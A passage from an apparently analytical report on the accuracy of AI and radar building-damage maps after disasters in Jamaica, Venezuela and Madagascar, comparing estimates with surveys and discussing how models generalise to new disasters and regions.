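People reading images supplied the comparison data for both DISHA and HASTE, so neither check would reveal damage invisible from above. The government's household survey could reveal such damage. Assessors from the labour ministry photographed each home, recorded its GPS position and assigned one of five damage levels, the Jamaica Observer (2025) reports. They had completed 100,000 assessments by March 2026, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026).

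*Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the first 86,616 households. Of their homes, 16% were destroyed, 36% had major damage and 36% had minor damage. The rest had no significant damage. The table compares the three parishes that overlap most with HASTE's maps.

| Parish | Minor damage | Major damage | Destroyed | Total | HASTE's estimate |
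|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Elizabeth | 4,777 | 7,181 | 2,394 | 14,352 | 20,000 |
| Westmoreland | 4,002 | 8,332 | 6,421 | 18,755 | 21,000 |
| St. James | 4,263 | 3,827 | 2,550 | 10,640 | 18,000 (Montego Bay scene) |

The totals are similar, but this does not validate HASTE. The survey counted households, while HASTE counted buildings, including shops, schools and sheds. The survey was also unfinished at that point, and HASTE's areas may not match the parish boundaries. Even if the totals were identical, the survey and HASTE could have disagreed about which buildings were damaged.

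The survey is more useful for judging what a map of severe damage would miss. In St. Elizabeth, 41% of households with recorded damage had damage below the "major" level, compared with 25% in Westmoreland. If SKAI's severe damage corresponds roughly to the survey's major damage, DISHA would leave out a larger share of affected households in St. Elizabeth than in Westmoreland, even if it made no mistakes.

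Housing probably explains part of this difference. Bello and colleagues estimate that 57% of homes in Westmoreland have wooden walls and metal roofs. Hurricane winds can destroy these homes completely. In St. Elizabeth, 82% of homes have concrete or block walls under a metal roof, so a storm is more likely to damage the roof and leave the walls standing.

Bello and colleagues combined Copernicus damage maps with wind speeds, survey data and field visits to estimate costs. They did not use the survey to test the AI maps, and no study found so far has matched the survey's GPS positions with DISHA's or HASTE's footprints.

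Such a match would show how much of the damage at each level the two systems found, including damage invisible from above. It would be less useful for measuring false alarms, because only 2% of surveyed households had no damage. To measure false alarms, assessors would also have to visit a random sample of homes whose owners had not asked for help.

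## Venezuela and Madagascar 2026: damage estimates that diverged

On 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela within a minute of each other. UNDP (2026) reported a month later that they had killed more than 5,300 people. In the first week, published counts of damaged buildings ranged from 855 to 58,870. Earlier that year, HASTE had mapped the city of Toamasina in Madagascar twice after a cyclone, and many buildings marked as damaged on the first map were marked as undamaged on the second.

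Dedicated damage models produced the AI maps whose methods are public. No account found so far mentions the use of a VLM in either response, although UNDP does not name the model behind its AI damage data.

### The Venezuelan estimates

The highest count came from radar. Corey Scher of the City University of New York and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University compared Sentinel-1 images taken just after the earthquakes with images from the previous year. NASA released the result, which covered the region from San Felipe, near the epicentre, to Caracas. CNN Chile's *Unos 59.000 edificios resultaron afectados por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) reports that NASA called the product preliminary and not yet validated.

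Two dedicated damage models used optical images. Robinson and colleagues ran HASTE on five scenes of the La Guaira coast. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* gives results from fAIr, the team's own AI tool, trained on xBD to grade damage.

UN-SPIDER, the UN programme that helps countries use satellite images in disasters, includes a count by Wuhan University in *Supporting the International Response*. EU Space's *Two earthquakes leave severe damage across northern Venezuela* reports a Copernicus count for part of one town.

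Official figures were much lower. The president of the National Assembly reported 855 damaged buildings on 29 June, according to a news report carried by RSOE EDIS, a disaster information service. BatchNode's *Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026) adds that 189 of these had collapsed completely. *Venezuela* (2026), from the European Commission's humanitarian department (DG ECHO), listed 1,520 destroyed or unsafe buildings by 2 July.

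| Source | Date | Area | Sensor | Method | What counts as damaged | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar analysis released by NASA | 24–25 June | San Felipe to Caracas | Sentinel-1 radar | Comparison with a year of earlier images | Abrupt surface change consistent with damage | 58,870 |
| HASTE | After 24 June | La Guaira coast, 210 km² | Optical satellites | Dedicated damage model, trained on each scene | Damaged pixels inside a building footprint | 8,400 of about 72,000 |
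| fAIr | 26–29 June | Caracas and five coastal areas | Optical satellites | Dedicated damage model, trained on xBD | Minor damage, major damage or destroyed | 22,069 of 220,350 |
| Wuhan University | Not given | Part of the Capital District | Optical satellite | Not described | Not defined | 2,194 of 8,505 |
| Copernicus | 26 June | Part of Caraballeda | Satellite | Expert grading | Destroyed, damaged or possibly damaged | 890 |
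| Government | 29 June | Venezuela | None | Official reports | Damaged, including collapsed | 855 |
| Figures compiled by DG ECHO | 2 July | Venezuela | None | Official and UN reports | Destroyed or unsafe | 1,520 |

The Copernicus figure is not a national total. DG ECHO (2026) counted 33 Copernicus damage maps by mid-July. UNOSAT's parent body, UNITAR, requested satellite images for OCHA the day after the earthquakes, according to the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026), but no UNOSAT building count has turned up. In the OpenStreetMap forum thread *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, a volunteer who checked the available maps reported finding only one UNOSAT analysis, near Caracas.

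### Differences that come from area and definition

The sevenfold difference between the HASTE and radar totals does not by itself mean that they contradict each other. UNDP's *The Power of Data* (2026) puts the number of structures in the affected area at 1.7 million, and HASTE covered about 4% of that number.

Damage totals leave out places that nobody mapped. The forum volunteer checked 109 places on the coast and found that 42, including the town of Naiguatá, lay outside the HASTE, Copernicus and volunteer mapping areas. The volunteer had not checked fAIr's damage map, which covered Naiguatá and flagged 21% of its buildings, the highest share in the six areas below.

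| Area, fAIr results | Buildings | Minor | Major | Destroyed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 12,074 | 1,507 | 246 | 9% |
| La Guaira | 18,430 | 2,680 | 424 | 140 | 18% |
| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 2,212 | 566 | 285 | 13% |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 311 | 64 | 59 | 8% |
| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 413 | 90 | 16 | 21% |
| Morón | 12,369 | 719 | 188 | 75 | 8% |

The estimates depend as much on the definition of damage as on the area mapped. In La Guaira, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda, which HASTE also mapped, fAIr flagged 14% of buildings, close to HASTE's 12%. Without counting minor damage, fAIr's share drops to 3%. Minor damage, the least reliable grade in satellite images, makes up 83% of all the buildings fAIr flagged.

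The official counts are narrower because they include a building only after someone has reported it, and in the first week rescuers were still searching the rubble. Counts of damaged health facilities also varied widely. DG ECHO listed 38 as affected on 2 July, while a day later ACAPS's *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026) reported up to 848, including those with possible damage.

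ACAPS, which analyses humanitarian crises for aid agencies, advised readers to treat the satellite figures as a range and to trust them more where sources agree. This works when the estimates cover the same area and define damage the same way, but the figures of 8,400 buildings on the coast and 58,870 across the region cover different areas, so they don't form a range. HASTE and fAIr also both use optical images taken from above, so their agreement is weak evidence about damage that such images don't show.

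### Differences that could be errors

The estimates diverged most clearly in Caracas. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team reports that the radar analysis detected no damaged buildings in its Caracas area, while fAIr flagged 13,827, or 1,753 excluding minor damage. ACAPS describes Greater Caracas as one of the two worst-hit places, so the radar analysis must have missed damage there.

fAIr's results may still be wrong. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team warns that much of the damage in Caracas is inside buildings or in weak ground floors, where satellites can't see it. Some of the buildings fAIr flagged may be intact, while badly damaged ones nearby went unflagged. The team calls its Caracas map a screening aid for human review.

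In Caraballeda, the Copernicus experts counted 890 affected structures in part of the town, while fAIr flagged 434 in its whole assessment area. If the two areas overlap fully, fAIr found at most half of the structures the experts counted. The true gap may be smaller, because the experts' total may include doubtful cases and fAIr could assess only places with images from both before and after the earthquakes.

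False alarms are a bigger danger across a whole region. If the radar analysis covered all 1.7 million structures and wrongly flagged 2% of the undamaged ones, it would produce about 33,000 false alarms, more than half of its total. One cause is that landslides and liquefaction, in which shaken wet soil behaves like a liquid, also change the radar echo, as Sun and Meng (2026) explain in *Generalization of Satellite-Based Building Damage Mapping Across Earthquake Events*. Their method tries to separate these changes from building damage, but their abstract on Venezuela and Myanmar gives no accuracy figures.

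Radar can also understate the damage. UN-SPIDER reports that one analysis showed little apparent damage in central Valencia, but the analysts warned that rubble might be hiding severe destruction there.

Robinson and colleagues report no recall or precision for HASTE in Venezuela. If its specificity was 95%, about 3,000 of the 8,400 flagged buildings were undamaged. The true number of damaged buildings would then be about 6,600 at 80% recall, or about 13,000 at the 43% recall measured for health facilities in Türkiye. HASTE's team recorded where overlapping scenes produced different results for the same building, so users can find some of the doubtful cases.

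Volunteers checked the areas that fAIr or HASTE had flagged. According to the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas*, they marked each hexagon, roughly 50 metres across, as "damaged" or "not sure". If more than half chose "damaged", the team treated damage in that hexagon as confirmed. The check can remove false alarms, but it can't find damage that both models missed, because nobody checked the unflagged areas. A confirmed hexagon can also contain several intact houses. The team left out the radar results because people can't easily confirm them by eye.

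### How the press reported the radar estimate

Scher and Van Den Hoek described their figure as a rapid, preliminary assessment that nobody had verified on the ground. Most of the coverage included that warning, but often below the headline and first line, the only parts many readers see.

| Outlet | Headline or opening | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| CNN Chile | Headline: some 59,000 buildings "were affected" (in Spanish) | The article says "could have" and quotes NASA's warning |
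| CBS News | Headline: satellite images "show" thousands of buildings damaged or destroyed | The summary says "may have" |
| Free Press Journal | Headline: over 58,000 buildings damaged | The article says "likely" and "preliminary" |
| Bernama | Opening line: close to 59,000 buildings "were damaged or destroyed" | The headline says "may have", and the warning comes later |

Bernama's *Venezuela Earthquakes May Have Damaged Nearly 59,000 Buildings* also first attributed the work to NASA researchers, then named the two university researchers. CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* (2026) and the Free Press Journal's *Satellite Data* also named NASA as the source, which may have made an experimental result sound like an official finding.

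DG ECHO's map of 2 July coloured each parish by its "estimated number of damaged buildings", citing NASA and the Joint Research Centre as sources. The highest figure for a single parish was 7,439, almost five times the 1,520 destroyed or unsafe buildings that the same map listed for the whole country. The text on the map omitted the caveat that the estimate was preliminary and gave no reason for the large difference between the two figures.

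### UNDP's damage and debris estimates

UNDP made its estimates with RAPIDA, a system that combines satellite images, AI damage detection, models of the shaking, and data on buildings and people. UNDP lists these inputs but does not publish the full calculation. A calculation of this kind would run roughly as follows:

1. A seismic model estimates how strongly the ground shook in each place.
2. Building and population data show what was standing there and who lived there.
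3. Engineering models estimate how much damage that shaking would cause.
4. Satellite images and AI damage maps show which buildings look damaged.
5. Repair costs turn the damage into money, and building sizes turn it into tonnes of debris.

UNDP's first estimate, on 26 June, was $6.7 billion in direct physical damage, with a range of $4.7 to $8.7 billion, excluding infrastructure (UN News, 2026). Later estimates were far higher. PreventionWeb reports $19.6 billion from the GRADE method, of which over 73%, or at least $14.3 billion, was damage to buildings. *Analytical estimate of damages caused by the June 24, 2026 earthquakes*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), puts damage to buildings alone at about $24 billion. Both building figures exceed UNDP's total, so leaving out infrastructure does not explain why that total was so low. In July, a new UN estimate put total damage at $37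 billion, according to UN Geneva's *Venezuela quake* (2026).

UNDP's (2026) debris estimate for La Guaira state also rose, from 1.2 million tonnes on 29 June to 2.1 million tonnes, or about 105,000 truckloads, on 24 July. The first estimate consisted of about 915,000 tonnes from buildings and 332,000 tonnes of household goods, and UNDP said it would change as field assessments arrived.

UNDP's *The Power of Data* attributes the increase to sharper images and field validation, but UNDP also said in its 24 July announcement that the new figure includes the Capital District, which the first one left out. UNDP does not say how much each change contributed. The estimate for La Guaira would be unchanged if the Capital District had 900,000 tonnes of debris, but would have risen by half if it had 300,000. The revision therefore does not show how wrong the first satellite-based estimate was.

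Tall buildings make such estimates especially sensitive to missed damage. A ten-storey block 30 metres high with a footprint of 400 square metres has 40 times the volume of a single-storey house with a footprint of 100 square metres. If debris increases in proportion to volume, missing that block omits as much debris as missing 40 houses, although the block counts as only one building when calculating a map's recall.

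### Who used the maps

The most specific evidence that a map affected a decision comes from UNDP's own account. In early July, UNDP and the Venezuelan government flew drones over the priority areas RAPIDA had identified. UNDP also says RAPIDA's results helped the government decide which municipalities and infrastructure to put first in its recovery plan, where to send engineers and how much demolition waste to expect.

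Evidence about HASTE is less direct. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) summarises a Microsoft article from September. According to Microsoft, OCHA distributed the HASTE analysis through its humanitarian network, and Catholic Relief Services and its local partner, Caritas Venezuela, used it to identify heavily affected areas and decide where to help first. The summary does not name any area whose priority changed, or quote a plan from before the analysis arrived.

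ACAPS found that every source ranked La Guaira first for damage, but they disagreed about whether Carabobo or the Capital District came second. La Guaira was already known to be badly hit, so a map may only have confirmed what agencies had heard from people there. But an agency with one spare team could have sent it to either Carabobo or the Capital District, depending on which map it used.

Some claims of benefit exceed the evidence. Euronews' *How NASA, Microsoft and the EU use AI* (2026) presented the maps as a way to speed up rescues, and Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026) linked Microsoft's first map to the rescue of missing people. Neither headline is evidence that a team reached anyone sooner. Ya Libnan, though enthusiastic about the technology, acknowledges that the reported uses do not show how many lives AI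 saved.

Qehaja (2026) writes in UNDP's *Better crisis data, faster recovery* that the analysis helped distinguish buildings that were safe to occupy from those needing repairs. But UNDP said in its July announcement that government engineers were inspecting buildings to decide this. Qehaja also writes that RAPIDA gave decision-makers in Madagascar a stronger basis for targeting aid after the February cyclones, but names no decision that it changed.

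### Two maps of Toamasina

Robinson and colleagues used HASTE to map Toamasina after Cyclone Gezani and mapped part of the city again six weeks later.

| | 15 February 2026 | 29 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 90 km² | 40 km² |
| Image supplier | Airbus | Vantor |
| Estimated damaged buildings | 23,000 | 13,000 |
| Share damaged | 55% | 43% |
| Recall | 97% | 83% |
| Precision | 79% | 87% |

The second map covered less than half the area of the first, so the drop from 23,000 to 13,000 damaged buildings does not mean that 10,000 were repaired. Both totals include only buildings larger than 50 square metres. The percentages imply about 42,000 such buildings in February and 30,000 in March, so the second map also covered a more densely built part of the city, and the shares of damaged buildings are not directly comparable either.

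Robinson and colleagues therefore compared buildings that were cloud-free in both images. Many had changed classification from damaged to undamaged. The researchers suggest this may be due to repair, cleanup, changed visibility or disagreement between the two models.

Model disagreement alone could produce a large drop. Suppose 10,000 buildings appear in both maps, 5,000 of them are damaged, and nothing changes between the two dates. The false-alarm figures below assume that each map's validation sample had the share of damage given above.

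| | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings flagged | 4,850 | 4,150 |
| Undamaged buildings flagged | 1,580 | 470 |
| All flagged buildings | 6,430 | 4,620 |

At least 1,810 buildings would appear to recover without any repairs. The number of false recoveries could be higher, because some buildings would also appear newly damaged.

Cleanup is just as misleading. If a family removes the rubble of a destroyed house, the model may detect only bare ground and no longer flag any damage. The map then shows the site the same way as a house with a new roof, although the family still has no home. A different satellite angle, haze or a tarpaulin can also hide a hole that is still there.

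Robinson and colleagues say that separating these explanations requires precisely aligned images and known error rates for both maps. An analyst could then take a random sample of the buildings whose classification changed and compare the two images. If a roof looks the same in both, the models probably disagreed. If it looks different, someone may still have to visit to find out whether the family has repaired it or only covered the hole.

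## Accuracy in regions and disasters absent from the training data

Neither xBD nor BRIGHT contains a disaster in Venezuela or Madagascar. The fAIr tool that graded buildings in Caracas was trained on xBD, which includes only one earthquake, in Mexico City.

A damage model can lose accuracy when the disaster is new to it, even in a familiar country, or when homes and streets like the local ones are rare in its training data. The first loss is a disaster gap and the second a regional gap. Nearly all the measurements concern dedicated damage models and disaster gaps. The evidence on VLMs is thin and mostly indirect.

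### Where the training images come from

Gupta and colleagues list 19 disasters in xBD. *BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 events since 2020, chosen mainly from developing countries. The table shows where the disasters happened and gives the number of events for places with more than one.

| Type | xBD | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | United States (6), Haiti | Myanmar, Mexico |
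| Wildfire | United States (3), Australia, Portugal | United States (2) |
| Earthquake | Mexico | Haiti, Türkiye, Morocco, Japan |
| Flood | United States, South Asia | Libya |
| Tsunami | Indonesia (2) | |
| Volcanic eruption | United States, Guatemala | DR Congo, Spain |
| Explosion | | Lebanon, Equatorial Guinea |
| Armed conflict | | Ukraine |

Eleven of xBD's 19 disasters happened in the United States and none in Africa. BRIGHT has four African events, but neither dataset has any from South America.

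Event counts don't show how unevenly the buildings are distributed across events. The earthquakes in Türkiye account for more than a third of BRIGHT's buildings, while the four African events together account for about 12%. Published counts of the countries in xBD also differ. Dietrich and colleagues count seven in their study of free Copernicus images, while *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) reports 15.

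General VLMs learn largely from captioned pictures on the web. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced the places named in English captions of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, in three widely used datasets. The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the pictures, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Caption language made a large difference, with South America's share reaching 26.4% in the Spanish captions of one dataset. The pictures are mostly ordinary photographs, and the private data behind newer commercial VLMs may have a different mix.

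### Why random splits overstate accuracy

The xBD competition randomly split images from ten disasters into training and test sets, with 80% for training, and used images from nine more disasters only for training. Every test image therefore shows a disaster that also appears in the training data.

According to Dietrich and colleagues, all 11,034 image pairs in xBD come from 66 large satellite tiles. If a test patch has eight neighbours, about six of them will be in the training set. The model has therefore trained on the next street in the same picture, with the same haze, shadows and roofs. It could learn the exact shade of grey that burnt plots have in that picture, which would help on the test patch but perhaps not at all in the next fire.

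A random split usefully measures how well a model can map the rest of a disaster area after someone has labelled part of it, but an agency without any labels needs the score on held-out events.

### Scores on familiar and held-out events

An early test came from 510, a data initiative of the Netherlands Red Cross. In *Multi-Hazard and Spatial Transferability of a CNN for Automated Building Damage Assessment*, Valentijn, Margutti and colleagues (2020) used 175,289 xBD buildings from 13 disasters in North America, Central America and Asia. They report that their model still performed well without labels from the test disaster, and call this the first evidence that such a model could work when there is no time to retrain it.

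But its performance varied greatly between disasters. Robinson and colleagues cite the same study as confirmation that models lose accuracy on new events. The variation may matter more to an agency than the average, because the agency can't tell in advance whether its map will be a good one.

*DisasterAdaptiveNet* (Hafner, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that takes the type of disaster as an extra input. It also proposed a new split of xBD that holds out whole disasters for testing. Dietrich and colleagues retested this model and several others on both the original xBD split and the new one, using Copernicus images with 10-metre pixels and merging the three damaged grades into one. The overall score weights location F1 at 30% and damage F1 at 70%.

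| Model | Overall, familiar | Overall, held-out | Location, familiar | Location, held-out | Damage, familiar | Damage, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple U-Net | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.597 | 0.502 | 0.831 | 0.799 |
| StrongBaseline | 0.760 | 0.690 | 0.595 | 0.444 | 0.831 | 0.796 |
| ChangeMamba | 0.800 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.362 | 0.863 | 0.780 |
| DisasterAdaptiveNet | 0.734 | 0.636 | 0.599 | 0.358 | 0.792 | 0.756 |
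| ChangeOS | 0.718 | 0.589 | 0.488 | 0.432 | 0.816 | 0.656 |

DisasterAdaptiveNet's score fell from 0.734 to 0.636, and about three quarters of that loss came from poorer building detection rather than poorer damage classification. An agency that already has good building footprints would avoid most of this loss. Information about the disaster type gave the model no advantage here, though it might help more with sharper images or separate damage grades.

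ChangeMamba was the best model on disasters in the training data, but the simple U-Net beat it on disasters left out of training. Dietrich and colleagues think ChangeMamba, which is more complex, memorised details of particular places. An agency that relied on the usual benchmark ranking would have chosen the worse of these two models for a new disaster.

The two test sets don't contain all the same disasters, so some of the drop could reflect harder images. Three disasters appear in both sets, though with different images. The U-Net's damage score fell from 0.956 to 0.833 for the Santa Rosa wildfire in California and from 0.615 to 0.385 for Hurricane Matthew in Haiti. It rose for the Guatemalan eruption, but the familiar test had only five patches from that disaster, all difficult.

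BRIGHT gives a cleaner comparison because Chen and colleagues held out each of the 14 events in turn, training on the other 13. BRIGHT's later images are radar. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the map and the labels agree by the area that either of them assigns to the class:

IoU = area in both ÷ area in either

The mIoU is the average over four classes: background, intact, damaged and destroyed. All seven models tested lost 12 to 15 points on held-out events. The table gives percentage scores for ChangeMamba, which did best on those events. The last column shows its scores when one labelled image pair from the new event was added for training and another for choosing the best version of the model.

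| Event | Familiar | Held-out | With labels from the new event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion, Beirut, Lebanon | 49.4 | 40.3 | 40.9 |
| Explosion, Bata, Equatorial Guinea | 40.5 | 39.2 | 40.3 |
| Eruption, Goma, DR Congo | 62.9 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| Eruption, La Palma, Spain | 65.1 | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| Earthquake, Les Cayes, Haiti | 42.4 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Earthquakes, Türkiye | 52.7 | 41.3 | 42.8 |
| Earthquake, Morocco | 44.1 | 42.9 | 43.5 |
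| Earthquake, Noto, Japan | 45.8 | 39.9 | 44.3 |
| Wildfire, Colorado, United States | 57.2 | 40.6 | 46.0 |
| Wildfire, Hawaii, United States | 60.7 | 36.1 | 50.9 |
| Cyclone, Kyaukpyu, Myanmar | 41.1 | 33.9 | 36.1 |
| Hurricane, Acapulco, Mexico | 47.0 | 28.5 | 39.0 |
| Flood, Derna, Libya | 63.3 | 37.0 | 45.5 |
| Armed conflict, Ukraine | 47.4 | 35.8 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.4 | 39.4 | 43.2 |

A score of 39.4% is worse than it looks, because background is easy to identify and counts for a quarter of the total. A map that outlined buildings as well as ChangeMamba does on familiar events, but marked them all as intact, would score about 42% with BRIGHT's overall mix of damage. It could never exceed 50%, because the two damage classes would score zero. ChangeMamba exceeded 50% on six events when they were familiar, but only on Goma when they were held out. On the other 13 held-out events, the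 score alone does not show that it found much damage.

### Is the gap about the disaster or the region?

To measure how region alone affects accuracy, researchers would test the same model on the same kind of disaster in several regions, with equally good images. No study found so far set out to do this for building damage, but a few comparisons within the published results come close.

On BRIGHT's four held-out earthquakes, ChangeMamba scored 41.4% in Haiti, 41.3% in Türkiye, 42.9% in Morocco and 39.9% in Japan. Japan is the richest of these countries and had the lowest score, so there is no sign that accuracy fell in poorer places. But all four scores are close to what a map showing no damage would get, so they may be similar because the model found little damage in any of the countries.

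Across all types of disaster, the four African events averaged 44.9% when held out of training, and the other ten averaged 37.2%. Most of that difference comes from Goma, where lava covered whole neighbourhoods and strongly changed the radar echo. Without Goma, the African average is 39.7%, no worse than the average for the other ten.

Results for two hurricanes in the Copernicus study suggest that a regional gap might arise when a model's training data leaves out the region. When Dietrich and colleagues trained the U-Net on images of both hurricanes, its damage score was 0.609 for Hurricane Michael in Florida and 0.615 for Hurricane Matthew in Haiti, so Haitian buildings were no harder to assess once the model had trained on some. When they trained it on Michael alone, its score on Matthew was 0.055. However, a model trained on only one Californian wildfire scored 0.868 on another.

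A model can fail on a new hurricane even within the United States. *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation* starts from the winning method of the xBD competition and applies it to Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in 2021. Without further training on labelled images from Ida, the method failed to detect damage. xBD already contains three other hurricanes that hit the United States, so a shortage of American images can't explain the failure.

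Having training data from the same country does not guarantee accuracy either. Tsunamis hit two parts of Indonesia in 2018, Palu in September and the coasts of the Sunda Strait in December. The U-Net's damage score was 0.834 for Palu when that event was in its training data, and 0.249 for the Sunda Strait when that event was held out.

Valentijn and colleagues found no correlation between performance and either region or hazard type. But their data covered only 13 disasters, none of them in Africa, so they could easily have missed a moderate regional gap. A regional gap would also be hard to detect in BRIGHT, where ChangeMamba's held-out scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points. To detect a 5-point gap with 80% probability, researchers would need roughly 33 events in each region, or fewer if they compared only one type of disaster.

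The results so far show that accuracy often falls in a new disaster, but they do not settle whether it falls further in regions poorly represented in the training data.

### Regional evidence on vision-language models

The clearest regional difference for a VLM comes from a task unrelated to damage. *CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well VLMs can help estimate local economic and social conditions from city images. The GDP test used 100 areas in each of 13 cities. Gemma 3 12B scored ten street photographs per area, rating each for 13 features such as greenery, windows and vehicles. A regression model then estimated each area's GDP from its average scores.

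The coefficient of determination (R²) was 0.40 for cities in the Global North and 0.17 for cities in the Global South. An R² of 1 would mean perfect estimates, and 0 would mean estimates no better than always giving the average. The gap in normalised error was smaller, at 0.79 for the North and 0.87 for the South.

The southern group is Beijing, Shanghai, Moscow, Mumbai, São Paulo, Nairobi and Cape Town, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Moscow's place in it is debatable. Shanghai and São Paulo both had an R² above 0.43, higher than the northern group as a whole, while Mumbai and Moscow were at or below zero. With so few cities and such wide variation, a different selection could have made the gap much larger or smaller.

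The result would matter for damage assessment if the VLM recognized less in southern streets, for example by overlooking windows or misjudging façades. But GDP can be hard to estimate even when the VLM reads the image correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that rich and poor households live side by side in some of these cities, so a street's appearance is a weaker guide to its economy. They also mention patchy or low-quality street photographs. Unlike GDP, a collapsed house is directly visible. The study included no damaged buildings or before-and-after pairs, so it gives a reason to test for a regional gap in damage readings but does not demonstrate one.

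Other studies found little or no gap. On DisasterM3, GPT-4.1 was about as accurate in the United States as elsewhere, though "elsewhere" combined rich and poor countries. DisasterVQA's regional scores rest on too few questions to show whether a gap exists. In *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, Liu and Zhang (2026) used Sora 2 to generate videos of 500 tourist attractions around the world and found them about equally faithful across regions and levels of development. But the study tested video generation rather than image reading, and famous attractions appear in far more photographs than the houses around them.

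### Possible causes of a regional gap

Unfamiliar buildings are the most obvious possible reason for lower accuracy in new regions and disasters. All the models in the Copernicus study became worse at finding buildings in disasters held out of training, and ChangeMamba's score for locating them fell by almost half. In Guatemala, Dietrich and colleagues found that a single large farm, unlike anything else in the data, caused their model to make errors.

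Radar has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues compared radar echoes from intact, damaged and destroyed buildings and found that their strength differed between disasters of the same type. They suggest building materials, street layout and the angle of the satellite as possible reasons. Neither study separates the effect of roofs or materials from that of everything else that differs between two places. The Jamaican roof study comes closest to a direct test. In that study, a model trained on data from Joplin performed poorly on tiled roofs and paved terraces.

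None of these experiments reports accuracy separately for dense informal settlements, where buildings are small and the gaps between them are narrow. Density can hide damage when the pixels are too coarse, as it did in Mexico City. The earthquake there damaged scattered buildings in otherwise intact blocks, and at 10 metres per pixel the U-Net's damage score was exactly zero, although it had trained on other images of the same earthquake. People who looked at the Copernicus images could not see the damage either. Sharper images would help, but shelters could still be missing from the map, as the survey in the Philippines found for many makeshift homes.

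Missing footprints lower recall directly:

recall over all damaged buildings = share of damaged buildings with a footprint × recall among them

If 70% of the damaged buildings in a town have footprints and the model finds 80% of those, it finds 56% of the damaged buildings. It misses more in the newest and poorest districts if mappers have not reached them. Robinson and colleagues warn that footprints from an old map can also be in the wrong place, so that the software reads pixels from a road or a neighbour's roof. They do not report how complete the footprints were in their African scenes, Toamasina and Derna, so the 97% recall in Toamasina applies only to mapped buildings.

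Mappers have to use radar when clear optical images are scarce, and BRIGHT shows roughly how much accuracy they lose. For five events with good optical images from after the disaster, Chen and colleagues trained the same models on optical or radar versions. DamageFormer, another dedicated damage model, had an mIoU of 69.8% with optical images and 65.6% with radar. For destroyed buildings, the figures were 63.7% and 55.0%. Using both kinds of image gave the best overall result, 70.8%. The models had been trained on all five events, so the loss in a new disaster could be different. The experiment also does not show whether poorer regions have fewer clear images, although cloud hid more than half the buildings in HASTE's Black River scene.

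The labels may be more accurate for some places than for others. Commercial annotators labelled xBD, and experts from US agencies checked a sample. BRIGHT's labels come mainly from Copernicus, UNOSAT and FEMA experts reading optical images, with some field visits. Chen and colleagues then reviewed them and changed "possibly damaged" to "intact" unless structural damage was clear. This makes the "damaged" label more trustworthy, but it also teaches a model to treat doubtful cases as intact. If outside annotators are unsure about earthen walls more often than about tiled roofs, more damaged earthen houses will be labelled intact.

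That mechanism is plausible, but no measurement supports it. A simple test would be to have local engineers and outside analysts label the same images separately, then send inspectors to the buildings where the labels differed.

### Labelling each new scene

If old examples transfer poorly, an agency can label part of the new image and train on that. This is attractive when existing datasets lack similar examples, as they did when the earthquakes struck Myanmar in March 2025. xBD had no event from the country, and BRIGHT had only the 2023 cyclone at Kyaukpyu. Together, the two datasets included a few of Myanmar's buildings and several earthquakes, but no earthquake damage in Myanmar.

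Robinson and colleagues list Myanmar among the places where their lab has responded to disasters, but they report no recall or precision for it. The case for labelling there therefore relies on results from elsewhere.

Some of those results are very good. After the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Maui, satellite images became available at 9 a.m. and the lab delivered its map by 1 p.m. Robinson and colleagues report 99% recall and 96% precision, though the damage was unusually easy to see. The better image features in their xBD experiment also needed only a few dozen labelled buildings per disaster.

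BRIGHT reports less encouraging results. With two labelled pairs from the new event, ChangeMamba regained 3.8 of the 12 points it had lost. For the cyclone in Myanmar, its score rose from 33.9% to 36.1%, compared with 41.1% when the training data included that event. More labelled pairs would probably help. Methods that adapt a model without any new labels did worse. Chen and colleagues tried five on another model. The best added 0.7 points, and one lowered the score by 2.4.

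The gain from the new labels also seems to depend on the size of the disaster area. The labels added at most 1.5 points in the four largest events, each with more than 500 image pairs, and an average of 5 points in the ten smaller events. One labelled patch may represent a small town fairly well, but not a region with many kinds of settlement.

That is a concern for a disaster like Myanmar's, where Copernicus analysed 57 areas. If every area needed its own labels, a single round in HASTE would take 57 to 114 hours of work, at one to two hours per area. The real delay would be shorter because one image can cover several areas and analysts can work in parallel, but the work still grows with the number of images.

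Labelling also can't reveal damage that is invisible from above. Microsoft's map of Türkiye had local labels but missed all four dialysis centres listed as damaged in field records.

Myanmar could provide a better test. Matching the photographs OCHA's field teams took there to the buildings on an AI-generated map would show how much damage the labels made from overhead images had missed, at least in the places the teams visited. No such comparison has turned up so far.

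## What humanitarian organizations should require before using a model

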